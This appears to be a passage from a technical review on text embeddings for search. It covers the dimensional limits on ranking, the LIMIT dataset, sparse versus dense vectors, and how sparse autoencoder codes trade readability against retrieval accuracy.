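The number of dimensions limits which documents a query can rank at the top. Suppose three documents have the one-dimensional coordinates 1, 2 and 3, and a document's score is its coordinate times the query's. A positive query puts the third document at the top and a negative query puts the first there, but no query can put the second there. More dimensions allow more combinations, but the number of possible sets of documents grows much faster as documents are added.

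The same paper introduces LIMIT, a dataset of simple, realistic searches based on this result, and reports that leading embedding models cannot solve it. The proof doesn't predict which combinations will fail in practice, and it doesn't cover searches where a few mistakes are acceptable or models that store several vectors per document.

Long sparse vectors can support more combinations of search results than shorter dense vectors. If every document had its own dimension, a query could return any set of documents by activating their dimensions, but this local code would not represent similarity between documents. Real sparse vectors also have a fixed length, and the model must still learn to produce the right query vector. Formal and colleagues found that LateOn, which uses a vector for each token, did better on LIMIT than SPARSEUP-v2.

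### Whether the smallest codes are the most readable

Within a single method, fewer active latents make a code smaller and easier to read but make search less accurate. Park and colleagues ran an intrusion test in which a language model picked out the odd passage 86% of the time for SAEs with 32 active latents and 76% of the time for those with 128. When they searched with embeddings rebuilt from the latents, the search score rose from 0.328 with 32 active latents to 0.371 with 128.

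Extremely sparse codes are easy to read but describe little of the item. In Guo and colleagues' codes for film reviews, some latents responded to words such as "I" and "today" when 64 were active. With only two active, each latent clearly stood for either praise or criticism, so a reader could name both immediately but would learn only whether the reviewer liked the film.

An embedding's size is a poor guide to how readable it is. The dense binary codes take only 16 or 32 bytes, but their dimensions have no names. SPARSEUP has named dimensions, but Formal and colleagues admit that its vectors look less clean than SPLADE-v3's, even though they retrieve better. In SPARSEUP, for example, the word fragment "cle" activates "cre", "ce", "Cole" and "cane".

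Attimonelli and colleagues' codes are much less sparse in practice than their nominal size of 32,768 latents implies. At most 497 latents were ever active in the collections they checked, which lets them store each position in 9 bits and cut a code from 1,024 bytes to 656. But with 128 active at a time, the average latent in use is active for about a quarter of all items, which is too often to identify anything specific. In one of their hardest tests, the codes had up to 160 active latents out of 199 in use, so they were close to dense vectors without negative numbers.

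A search service could avoid the trade-off by ranking with compact codes and running an SAE only on the few results it shows. Storage would then hardly matter for the readable code. But the explanation would be based on a different code from the one used for ranking, so a latent shared by the query and a document might not be the reason that document came first.
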